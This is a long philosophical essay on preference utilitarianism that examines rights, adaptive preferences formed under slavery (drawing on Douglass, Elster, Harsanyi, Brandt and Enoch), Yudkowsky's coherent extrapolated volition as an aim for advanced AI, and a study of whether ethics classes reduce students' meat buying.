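John Stuart Mill defended individual liberty without appealing to rights that are independent of utility. Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, quotes Mill's view that utility is "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions". Rights based on utility fit easily within preference-based ethics, as rules that people should follow because doing so satisfies more preferences in the long run. But these rights lose their justification if the facts change, as Hare's condemnation of slavery does in Juba.

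Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, describes another way to combine rights with preferences, in which a right gives certain preferences extra weight when a government adds up everyone's preferences. If people have a right to political speech, a speaker's wish to speak counts for more than an equally strong wish for a parking space. The extra weight can be large or small, but not every preference can have it, because counting all preferences ten times as much would not change the result.

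Regan's proposal can protect the two readers' choices. Suppose each man's preference about his own reading has strength 1, and his preference about the other's reading has strength 3. The table shows the totals with ordinary weights and with preferences about one's own reading counted five times.

| Outcome | Ordinary total | Total with rights |
|---|---|---|
| The prude reads | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
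| Nobody reads | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| The libertine reads | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

With the extra weight, each man gets his way about his own reading, and the libertine gets the book. But both men still prefer the outcome that now has the lowest total to this one, so the weighted sum no longer measures how well their preferences are satisfied.

Giving extra weight to victims' losses also fails to protect very small minorities. Counting each victim's loss 100 times has the same effect as counting hatred at a hundredth of its strength, which still allowed a country of 10 million to expel 99 people.

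A side constraint protects even one person because it holds whatever the sum of preferences favors. Someone who accepts it therefore gives up the view that preferences alone determine what is right. They can still use preferences for most decisions, and they still have to respect what people want for their own lives. When the prude refuses to read a novel, that settles the matter because the decision is his, not because his dislike of the book outweighs others' desire for him to read it.

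Someone who accepts side constraints must also explain which rights people have. Suzumura considers letting people's preferences decide this too, including their preferences about procedures. For example, three children may care whether their father divides a cake equally or lets them agree to divide it equally themselves, even though they get the same amount either way. He finds that the conflict between rights and unanimous preference can return even when everyone prefers the system of rights they have.

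Deciding rights by preference is riskier still when people disagree. A majority that wants to expel a minority may also prefer that the minority have no right to stay. Slaveholders in 1860 claimed a right to their slaves as property. To reject their claim, we need a reason why people can't be property, and the number of people who believed otherwise doesn't affect whether that reason is good.

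## The contented slave: preferences shaped by oppression

Someone who relies on preferences alone can condemn slavery only if the slaves want freedom, and slavery itself may weaken or destroy that wish. A right not to be owned avoids this problem because it applies whatever the slaves want.

Suppose 90 free people each gain 2 units from the labour of 10 slaves, and each slave loses 30 units by being unfree. The total loss is 300 and the total gain is 180, so the sum counts against slavery. If the slaves grow so used to their lives that each loses only 15, the total loss falls to 150 and the sum favours slavery. Nobody hates the slaves, and the free people gain no more than before, so the result has changed only because the slaves have come to want less.

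Apart from rights, the repairs discussed so far do little about preferences shaped by oppression. Widening the moral circle doesn't help, because the circle already includes the slaves. A filter can remove preferences from the total, but it can't add the preference for freedom that a contented slave lacks. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't help either if people are well off whenever they get what they want, because a contented slave is then well off.

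### Making slaves content

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, described in his 1845 *Narrative* how a master tried to produce such contentment. He wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one", and that the slave must see no inconsistency in slavery and must feel that it is right. Douglass's owner, Thomas Auld, advised him to make no plans for the future and to depend on Auld for his happiness.

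The advice did not work. Douglass caulked ships in Baltimore for up to nine dollars a week, and every Saturday he had to hand the money to Auld's brother Hugh. When he brought home six dollars, Hugh sometimes gave him six cents back as encouragement. Douglass took this as an admission that he had a right to all his wages. He found that whenever his condition improved, he wanted freedom more. If he was typical, slaves treated as well as those on Hare's island would not stay contented for long.

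Observers can also wrongly infer contentment from a slave's behaviour. In the weeks before his escape, Douglass worked steadily to avoid suspicion, and Hugh was so pleased that he gave him 25 cents. Douglass supposed that Hugh thought him more satisfied than ever. Imagine that out of 100 slaves, 90 want freedom and 10 are content. If half of the 90 hide their wish for freedom, 55 slaves will seem content, and 45 of them will be pretending.

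Still, some people do stop wanting what they can't have. Sen and Williams noted that someone living under a very oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom, or may never have learned to. Sen often cited a survey that health researchers carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows in rural India were usually worse off than widowers, but only 2.5% of the widows surveyed said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers.

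The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives similar examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without clean water did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise, and they then began to demand better services. In Kerala, a woman named Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for many years while only men moved up to better-paid work. She did not protest, because she took this to be how things were.

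### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named such wants "adaptive preferences" in an essay that Sen and Williams included in their collection. His model is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

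On Elster's account, the discomfort of wanting something out of reach pushes the fox toward wanting it less, without his choosing or noticing the change. Elster doubted that rulers often bring this about on purpose. They benefit when their subjects expect little, but the subjects adapt because constant frustration is hard to bear. Thomas Auld's failure fits this view. Yet a master who keeps slaves ignorant of other ways to live probably makes it easier for them to adapt, even if he can't dictate what they want.

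Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by considering what happens when the options change back. Suppose a farm worker who dreaded the city moves there and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, he should still prefer it after returning to the farm. If he goes back to preferring the farm, he is probably adapting to wherever he is. The test isn't perfect, since a person can also acquire an addiction that persists after he moves back.

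Adaptation also differs from what Elster called character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their desires, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers advise. Someone who has failed to win a promotion might take up music in her free evenings and come to love it, making what she can have more attractive. A person who adapts tends instead to devalue what he can't have, often more than he needs to.

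In one of Elster's examples, a free civilian might think it better to be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once imprisoned, he might rank being a guard above even being a free civilian. Elster proposed that a person's preferences are not autonomous if losing options makes him reverse his ranking like this. Someone who had calmly accepted captivity might stop preferring one life to the other, but he would have no reason to reverse his ranking.

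Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that a person who makes the best of bad options has not necessarily adapted their preferences to them. A hungry fox who leaves to look for other food may still think the grapes are sweet. Douglass believed that thousands more slaves would have fled if they could have borne to leave their friends. Those who stayed for that reason preferred slavery among friends to freedom alone, but they would surely have preferred freedom among friends to either. A utilitarian who counted their staying as a preference for slavery over freedom would be comparing the wrong options.

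### Changing the wants instead of the world

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke explains that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit what someone wants, or by changing what she wants to fit the world. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, we have no reason to favour the first method, such as giving a starving man food, over the second, such as making him want to die.

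Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Connecting everyone to the machine would maximize satisfaction without improving anything else, so a utilitarian who cares only about total satisfaction would have to do it.

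One might object that people strongly prefer to have nobody tamper with their wants. Zinke answers that the machine could remove that preference first.

A better reply is to count the wishes people had before their preferences were changed, as Singer's debit view does for an animal that wanted to go on living. Removing a free man's wish to stay free might then count as frustrating it. This reply would cover a man whom slavers capture and then condition, but not a person born into slavery who never formed the wish.

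Changing someone's wants is not always wrong. Zinke gives the example of a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. Zinke therefore considers a rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences if we can, and change them only if we can't. The rule seems to rest on respect for autonomy, which a utilitarian who values only satisfaction can't appeal to. It would also recommend teaching contentment to slaves who had no prospect of freedom.

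Elster raised a similar difficulty about the Industrial Revolution. Suppose workers had modest wants before it, and their satisfaction was 80. Industry then raised their incomes, but their hopes rose even faster, so their satisfaction fell to 70. They would still refuse to go back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to prefer the earlier society. One who looks only at how people rank the two societies gets no answer, because the people in each society prefer their own.

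Elster rejected both results. He thought some loss of satisfaction could be worthwhile if people's wants became more their own, and that nobody should solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers". He admitted a gap in the argument, since some of the workers' frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could discount. But a contented slave could also become less satisfied after being freed, without having had any unrealistic expectations. Even Douglass, who had longed to escape, felt lonely and afraid of kidnappers soon after he reached New York. Someone who had never wanted to leave might be less satisfied for years and still be right to refuse to return.

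### Harsanyi's true preferences

A preference utilitarian can reply that the contented slave's stated preference isn't the one that counts. Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true ones. As he explains in the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, true preferences are those she would have under three conditions:

- She has all the relevant facts.
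- She always reasons with the greatest possible care.
- She is in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

He thought that counting only these fitted his principle of preference autonomy, because the corrected preferences are still hers rather than a philosopher's.

Ruth, a hypothetical slave born on a Maryland plantation, says she would rather remain a slave than be free. She believes that black people in the free states live in misery. She gave up hoping for freedom long ago because hoping hurt, and she is afraid even to think about leaving. She also believes that a good woman serves the family that raised her.

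Full information would correct her picture of the North. Douglass himself had assumed that northerners must be poor because they owned no slaves. Then, in New Bedford, Massachusetts, he met Nathan Johnson, a black working man who had a neater house and read more newspapers than most slaveholders in Douglass's home county.

Careful reasoning should undo the effect of Ruth's lost hope. She stopped wanting freedom because wanting it was painful, which has nothing to do with what freedom is like. Enoch compares this kind of change to believing that the number of stars is even because someone offered you money to. He doesn't blame people who adapt this way, since adapting may help them survive. Harsanyi wanted to set aside strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice, so his third condition deals with Ruth's fear.

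Her belief about service is harder to remove, because no fact about wages or houses contradicts it and it may fit well with everything else she believes. Harsanyi could answer that this is a moral preference, and he adds up only personal ones. That answer works if Ruth would like to be free for her own sake and stays out of duty, but not if she has come to want a life of service for herself. So his test removes her preference for slavery if it rests on ignorance, fear or lost hope, but may leave it in place if service has become her ideal.

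### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more psychological test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises or blames her or tells her what to value. Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

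Ruth would picture Nathan Johnson's house, wages she could keep, and children nobody could sell. Picturing these would correct her beliefs about the North, as Harsanyi's test does, and it might also revive her hopes.

Brandt's test could also undermine Ruth's ideal of service. Suppose her mother scolded her as a child whenever she talked about leaving, and she now connects leaving with disgrace. If she repeatedly pictures leaving and no scolding follows, the connection may weaken. Her wish to serve would then fade, even though she had learned no new fact that counted against it.

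It is doubtful that this makes the wish irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, describes the therapy as an attempt to change associations people learned through childhood conditioning. On this criticism, Brandt's method distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Vivid facts can also weaken desires worth keeping. A nurse who pictured infected wounds often enough might lose her wish to help patients.

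The test's result also depends on how thoroughly the oppressor trained his victim. If Ruth's training left her with a wish to remain a slave that no amount of picturing could change, Brandt would have to call that wish rational. Another slave with the same information but a less thorough master would stop being content and want freedom. It is hard to believe that slavery is worse for the second woman because her master trained her less thoroughly.

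### When the preference survives

Either test would probably give different results for Nussbaum's two examples. Information changed what the women in Andhra Pradesh wanted. But Jayamma already knew that only men received promotions, so more facts about the kiln might not have changed what she wanted.

Enoch discusses a harder case, in which a young woman in a very conservative society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may know exactly what hunger is doing to her. On a view Enoch takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, we should check whether this preference conflicts with her desires about what to desire. If it doesn't, and she is glad to be the kind of woman who wants this, Frankfurt's view gives no reason to think the preference isn't fully her own. But Enoch thinks the lack of conflict makes her less autonomous.

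His solution is to consider where the preference came from. He argues that adaptive preferences are not fully autonomous if injustice caused them, and that satisfying them may therefore do less for a person's well-being. This explains what is wrong in the hungry woman's case and in Ruth's, however contented they are. It also gives no reason to discount the disappointed musician's preferences, since nobody wronged her by failing to give her talent.

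However, as with Rawls's refusal to count the slaveholder's profits, we have to know what is unjust before we can apply Enoch's solution. Nussbaum openly accepts this. She argues that justice requires fundamental entitlements that are partly independent of what people prefer, because unjust conditions often shape their preferences.

### Why corrected preferences should count

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's good depends on what she wants should look beyond her actual wants. Sobel sets out this challenge and tries to answer it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

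Enoch compared correcting preferences to repairing a watch. We change the battery because we want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right and there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, if Ruth's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear what is wrong with them. If we correct them because they don't match what is good for her, we seem to assume that something other than her desires makes it good.

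Utilitarians could say that they correct preferences because this gives more believable results. Enoch thought this was not enough, since one could adjust almost any theory until it gave the results one wanted. It is natural to suspect utilitarians of doing this in Ruth's case, because if she still wanted to be a slave after learning the facts and reasoning carefully, most people would assume that the process had gone wrong.

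Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might let her clean her palate between samples and change the order in which she tries them. We can do this without knowing in advance which flavour she should like best, because we only want her to react to the ice cream itself and not to the taste of toothpaste. Likewise, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart may be picturing a happy marriage, though the two of them are badly matched. Sobel says that, in a sense, she doesn't want the marriage they would actually have.

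This is a good answer when a preference rests on a mistake. If Ruth refuses freedom because she imagines misery in the North, she is not refusing the life she would actually have there. But Sobel's reason for correcting preferences gives much less support to removing her ideal of service, because she could see both lives accurately and still prefer the one her owner trained her to prefer.

Ruth may also be unable to see both lives accurately. In earlier work, Sobel had pointed out that nobody can learn what each of many possible first kisses would be like, because after one of them the rest would no longer be first kisses. Similarly, Ruth can't know what it is like to have grown up free and still be the person who grew up on the plantation. Elster had a related worry that people who spent alternate years of childhood in the town and the country would be better informed when choosing between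 them, but would have less settled characters.

Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute has continued. In a talk at the University of Michigan, the philosopher Dorsey argued that such theories need to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most of their supporters think. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) disagrees, arguing that it is a mistake to use ideal conditions to erase or replace adaptive attitudes.

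A utilitarian may not need to appeal to ideal conditions to condemn most real slavery. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's proposal to rely on what people already want for its own sake, and to use information only to work out how to get it. Even if Ruth has no wish for freedom, she probably wants to keep her children, to rest when she is ill and not to be beaten. Slavery puts all of these at risk, so her present desires count heavily against it. Enoch objected that Hubin must also justify favouring some desires over others. That is fair, but desires for rest and safety are much less suspect than those a philosopher predicts she would have after therapy. The proposal fails only for a slave whose owner has trained her out of those desires too, or happens to satisfy them.

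### Who decides what she really wants?

Slaveholders often claimed to know what was good for slaves better than the slaves did. If officials may replace a person's stated preferences with the ones they think she would have on reflection, a future slaveholder like Thomas Auld can use the same power. He would say that a slave who wants to leave is confused, and would stay if she were calmer and better informed. Harsanyi's definition rules this out only if officials apply it honestly.

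Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy, which helps to explain the danger. A person has one kind when her life follows her own deep commitments, and the other when she has the final word about it. The hungry woman may lack the first because injustice formed her commitments, but forcing her to eat would take away the second as well. Enoch therefore thinks that adaptive preferences weaken the case against interfering without removing it. He criticises John Stuart Mill for treating Mormon women's consent to polygamy as settling whether the state could step in, whatever had shaped that consent. But he also warns that if a polygamous marriage is a woman's best option, a ban that changes nothing else will make her worse off.

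Much of the disagreement may come from treating two inquiries as one. *Adaptive preferences* (2020) distinguishes theories that try to explain well-being from political theories meant to help reduce oppression, and argues that each can inform the other. We can believe that Ruth is worse off than she thinks without believing that we may overrule her decisions about how to live.

Adapted preferences also make it hard to measure how free someone is. If freedom means being able to do what one wants, a master can make his slaves freer by training them to want less. Some propose measuring freedom by reasonable preferences instead of actual ones. *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings* (2023) argues that this is unnecessary, because a person's all-things-considered preferences still contain information about whether having an option matters to her self-expression.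 A contented slave might never want to leave but still want the choice. However, thorough enough training could remove that wish too.

Elster suggested a more practical check, which doesn't require guessing what an ideally informed Ruth would choose. If someone wants to do something, is free to do it and knows she is free not to, then her desire can't result from a lack of alternatives. So Ruth's owner could free her and offer her wages to stay, and Juba's rulers could do the same with their slaves.

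A preference utilitarian has good reason to recommend this even if every slave on the plantation seems content, since many may be hiding their wishes as Douglass did. But suppose she knew that all of them were sincere and would still want to be slaves after any amount of reflection. If their owner refused to free them because he enjoyed his profits, every preference left to count would favor keeping them enslaved, unless reflection changed his.

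## Coherent extrapolated volition: what everyone would want after reflection

Reflection might leave a slave content to serve, but it might also persuade her owner to free her. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed considering everyone's reflective wishes together when choosing an aim for an AI far more capable than any human. He argued that the AI should do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. He didn't want programmers to write their own moral opinions into the AI, because people a few years later might see those programmers as we now see people who accepted slavery.

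Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so box B is what Yudkowsky called his volition. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what that person would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky described four:

- People know more. This corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's.
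- They think faster and better, so they notice solutions and arguments they would otherwise miss.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI should not count it as part of his volition.
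- They grow up further together. The AI predicts how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each of them thinking alone.

Harsanyi excluded hatred from the total, whether or not people approved of their own hatred. Yudkowsky considered extrapolating people's compassion without their hatred, but preferred to rely on their own wish to be better. Extrapolation removes Fred's wish to murder because he would disown it, but a man who is proud of his hatred might keep it.

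### Agreement instead of a majority

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree, which is what "coherent" means here. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example that the AI should prevent human extinction if nearly everyone would want that, but take no action on pizza toppings if people would never agree about them.

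Coherent extrapolated volition differs from majority rule because it considers how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. By "muddled" he meant self-contradictory, like the wishes of someone who would complain whether or not they got a banana. An ordinary preference utilitarian would also let the 10% win if they cared enough, but would not usually discount the majority's preference for being muddled.

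Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement before steering people toward a particular future than before preventing one. He gave no formula for any of this. Before he finished the essay, he worried that requiring so much agreement could make a flawed starting design too hard to replace, and he decided these rules might belong in a later society instead.

Yudkowsky expected agreement partly because hatreds often cancel out, since each side in a conflict wants the other to lose. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, which he compared to photons in a laser. This is plausible for two groups that hate each other, but it is less reassuring for Williams's small minority, because the wishes of millions of people who all hate the same few thousand also reinforce each other.

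### Reflection in a slaveholding society

If someone could have used this procedure in the United States in 1860, it would have counted enslaved people, who were a majority in South Carolina. Nationally, reflection would have had to change many free people's minds to produce a majority against slavery.

Reflection might well have changed some people's views on slavery. Hugh Auld thought Frederick Douglass was satisfied just before Douglass escaped, and a planter who knew what his slaves wanted could no longer make that mistake. A planter who said that slaves couldn't reason, but punished them for planning to escape, was being inconsistent. A northern shopkeeper who gained a little from cheap cotton might have stopped supporting slavery once he understood what it did to people.

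Other people's ideals might have survived reflection. A planter might have wished to be a sterner master, and Ruth, the imaginary slave in the previous section, might have wished to be a more devoted servant. Making them more like the people they wished to be could have strengthened both wishes.

Even if most free people had still favoured slavery after reflection, the slaves' strong objections would probably have kept that preference from counting as agreement. But if slaveholders had objected just as strongly to abolition, there would have been no agreement on that either, and an AI that acted only on agreement would have left slavery in place. Requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about doesn't settle the matter, since one can describe abolition as preventing future slavery or as bringing about a new kind of society. So reflection would have had to persuade many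 slaveholders, or the AI would have had to act without their agreement.

Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified that federal law had abolished slavery everywhere instead of letting white people in each state vote on it. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If people could inspect and reject the result of their own extrapolation, they might reject the moral progress it was meant to find.

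If nobody inspects the result of the extrapolation, nobody can stop the AI when the procedure has gone wrong. Yudkowsky suggested that a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might review the outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but not change any details. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* objects that the procedure does not guarantee that people today would endorse the extrapolated values. That is true, but a procedure that guaranteed the approval of Americans in 1800 could not have corrected their views on race.

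### A perfectly consistent oppressor

Reflection may not bring people together. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people and whose values are perfectly consistent. He has made no mistake of fact or logic, so reflection gives him nothing to correct. Sharon Street, another philosopher, calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics".

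*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on Street's work, distinguishes three responses to this Caligula:

- Kantians think he could not exist, because anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to certain moral principles.
- Humeans think he could exist and could have a reason to torture, since a person's reasons depend on what that person values.
- Moral realists think he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values.

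Street defends the Humean view in *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012). It sounds wrong to say that Caligula has a reason to torture anyone. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), Street replies in part that we should put aside such linguistic intuitions.

If the Kantians are right, a slaveholder who reasoned well enough would have to accept that slavery was wrong, but neither of the other views guarantees this. Even so, real slaveholders wouldn't necessarily end up like Caligula, since most people care about somebody else and few would say they wish they were crueller. Yudkowsky relied on what human beings have in common, and he doubted that any moral argument would persuade every open-minded person. Whether reflection would change the majority therefore depends largely on human psychology.

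Arbital also gives Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means. When a person asks what is right, she is asking what she would want if she were fully informed, had weighed every argument, understood herself completely and could control her impulses. If her reflective self would oppose torture, she can truly say that Caligula is acting wrongly, even if he would never agree. Changing her brain would not change what is right in the sense she uses now, so training her to accept slavery would not make it right in that sense. But Caligula, using the word in his own sense, can just as truly call torture right. The collective procedure can settle what the AI does, but it can't show that either of them is mistaken. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match the procedure's result.

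One Caligula among millions of kind people may seem harmless, but that depends on how the procedure combines their wishes. Arbital mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which representatives of different views bargain, each spending limited influence on what matters most to them. In the original version, if they reach no agreement, a lottery makes one participant dictator. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For the majority, the lottery is then worth

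0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The majority would rather have nothing, which is worth 0. So the 1% could demand every resource in return for not creating hell. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and in a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that it was reason enough not to start the bargaining from such a lottery.

### If most people stay selfish

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a more ordinary danger, that only 20% of people might care about kindness after reflection. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%. He called this "a real possibility" and discussed the risk of a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority".

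Yudkowsky still refused to add a bill of rights. He thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway. If they didn't, the programmers or a Last Judge could refuse to start the AI.

Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard for a case in which 90% of people would accept the enslavement of artificial beings:

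1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and works out the result.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to building it. They can accept or reject the result but can't edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again, leaving out any part of people's reasoning that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' extrapolated selves judge the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

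The third step seems fair, because people who would ignore others if given the chance have little ground to complain when others ignore them. But it isn't clear who counts as "others". The filter might remove much of what meat eaters want if hens count, but it does nothing for hens if only human beings do. The safeguard also depends on who builds the AI. If the contributors had been South Carolina's planters, and reflection had left their views unchanged, they could have rejected any result that ended slavery.

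Someone who would stop the AI if 80% of people approved of torture after reflection is relying on a moral standard that the 80% don't share. Stopping it is a sensible precaution, but it means she doesn't believe such agreement is enough to make something right.

### An hour's discussion about meat

Nobody can carry out Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but researchers can test whether a little reflection changes what people do. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat and talked about it for 50 minutes, while the others did the same with an article by Singer about giving to charity. All the students could also watch a video related to their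 article.

Two of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected students who discussed meat to buy substantially less of it. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable difference, because philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat was wrong but reported eating it about as often. Schwitzgebel (2013) had also reviewed the few earlier studies of ethics teaching, which suggested no overall effect on behaviour.

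The researchers surveyed the students and obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of them. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude most small snacks and drinks.

| Measure | Discussed meat | Discussed charity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Larger purchases with meat, before the discussion | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Larger purchases with meat, after the discussion | 45.3% | 51.9% |
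| All purchases with meat, before the discussion | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| All purchases with meat, after the discussion | 24.8% | 28.7% |
| Voucher purchases without meat or fish | 10% | 10% |

In the group that discussed meat, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell by about an eighth, and the effect seemed to last at least several weeks. Many students apparently bought a little less meat, and the researchers could identify only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian.

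The vouchers were for a free $10 meal at one campus restaurant. They showed no difference between the groups, but only a third of the students used them, so this was a weak test.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), the same three researchers had 730 students in three classes read and discuss Rachels's article. Half also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Students again ate less meat afterwards. The researchers also cite a 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues, who found that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it. So the effect is probably real, at least for American students.

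It is less clear that reflection caused the change. In the 2020 study, students' opinions about factory-farmed meat explained less than 2% of the differences in how often they bought meat afterwards. The video may have upset some of them, or they may have copied their teachers, since vegetarians led all the discussions about meat. Students' opinions also varied with the teacher. In one teacher's groups, 27% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 59% in another's. If that difference came from the teaching, what people conclude after reflection may depend heavily on whom they reflect with.

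Discussion may also push people away from an argument's conclusion. Students who read Singer's argument against buying luxuries were less inclined to plan to avoid luxuries than students who had discussed meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest this might be a backlash, although the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought buying luxuries was wrong.

Both assigned articles argued for the same side, though the teachers discussed objections. The researchers chose meat as the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat would be better. They were testing whether discussion could move students toward that conclusion, while Yudkowsky's proposal depends on what people would conclude if nobody chose the conclusion in advance.

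Many philosophy professors have spent far more than six hours on ethics, but they report eating about as much meat as their colleagues. If every further hour of discussion cut meat purchases by another eighth, six hours would more than halve them. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the professors' opinions matter more than what they eat, because someone who eats meat and disapproves of it may wish to be a person who doesn't eat it. That is a good reply for people who do disapprove, but most students still did not agree after the discussion that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical.

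The studies support the claim that people's habits and opinions about meat can change after a short discussion. They are weak evidence that nearly everyone would eventually agree, and even weaker evidence that slaveholders would have, since slaveholders had much more to lose than a student choosing a meal without meat.

### Whose wishes to extrapolate

Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate the wishes of living humans but not of other animals, so hens would get protection only if enough people, after reflection, wanted it strongly enough. In 2004 he left the question of chimpanzee citizenship to the majority of extrapolated humans. Arbital gives three arguments for this approach.

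The first argument against including animals from the start is that doing so might make a mistake permanent. If including them is right, people will want it after reflection, and the AI will then do it. The second is that we can care about animals' welfare without letting their extrapolated wishes shape the world. An animal made vastly more intelligent might want to rule over other animals and make them suffer. The third is that it is fairer to people who disagree if those who care about animals use their own share of influence to protect them, as other people use theirs for other causes.

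On this approach, a minority could protect hens even if most people didn't care about them. Suppose 10 people in 100 each have a preference of 20 units for ending cages, and the other 90 each have a preference of 2 units for keeping them. The hens' supporters would win by 200 units to 180, although they would lose a vote by 90 to 10. Arbital adds that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI. That seems right for food, since such an AI could presumably make good substitutes for meat.

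The philosopher Adrià Moret argued in 2023 that extrapolating only human wishes is not enough. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes including every being with a reasonable chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. Moret compares Yudkowsky's proposal with one that extrapolates only men's wishes. Reflective men might decide to treat women as equals, but it would be unfair to make women depend on that. Moret also argues that factory farming should lower our confidence in what humans would want after reflection, just as we would have even less confidence in men's reflective wishes if men had tortured and killed women on that scale for a small benefit.

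Moret is especially worried about conscious computer programs. People might create enormous numbers of them for research or entertainment, and copying a suffering program could be far easier than raising a suffering animal. If the AI has to count each new being's wishes as soon as it exists, the victims' desire to stop suffering will weigh against creating more of them.

Yudkowsky's first argument is unconvincing because it assumes that including animals can be right only if humans would want it after reflection, which Moret denies. Arbital also acknowledges that the first two arguments, taken alone, would equally allow the AI's builders to leave out everyone except themselves. The case for including all humans but no animals therefore depends mostly on the third. Part of its appeal is practical, because people who feel excluded may try to stop the project, whereas hens can't. But Yudkowsky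 also includes babies and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, because leaving out powerless people would be unfair to them. Moret replies that leaving out powerless animals is just as unfair. An agreement among only those with the power to obstruct it could also have left out South Carolina's enslaved majority in 1860.

Even if only human beings count, there are alternatives to giving each living person an equal share of influence. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines a rich woman who wants influence to match people's present power and an old-fashioned man who wants to include everyone who has ever lived. Giving more weight to the powerful would have favored slave-owning planters, while including the dead would add many generations of people who accepted slavery.

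One difficulty with Moret's proposal is that predators might want to keep hunting. Moret answers that their victims would object far more strongly. Another difficulty is that very numerous animals might dominate the result. When a reader raised ants as an example, Moret replied that ants could want very different things after extrapolation, and might want to become much more intelligent. That makes it less certain that they would dominate, but it also makes it hard to say what including them would achieve.

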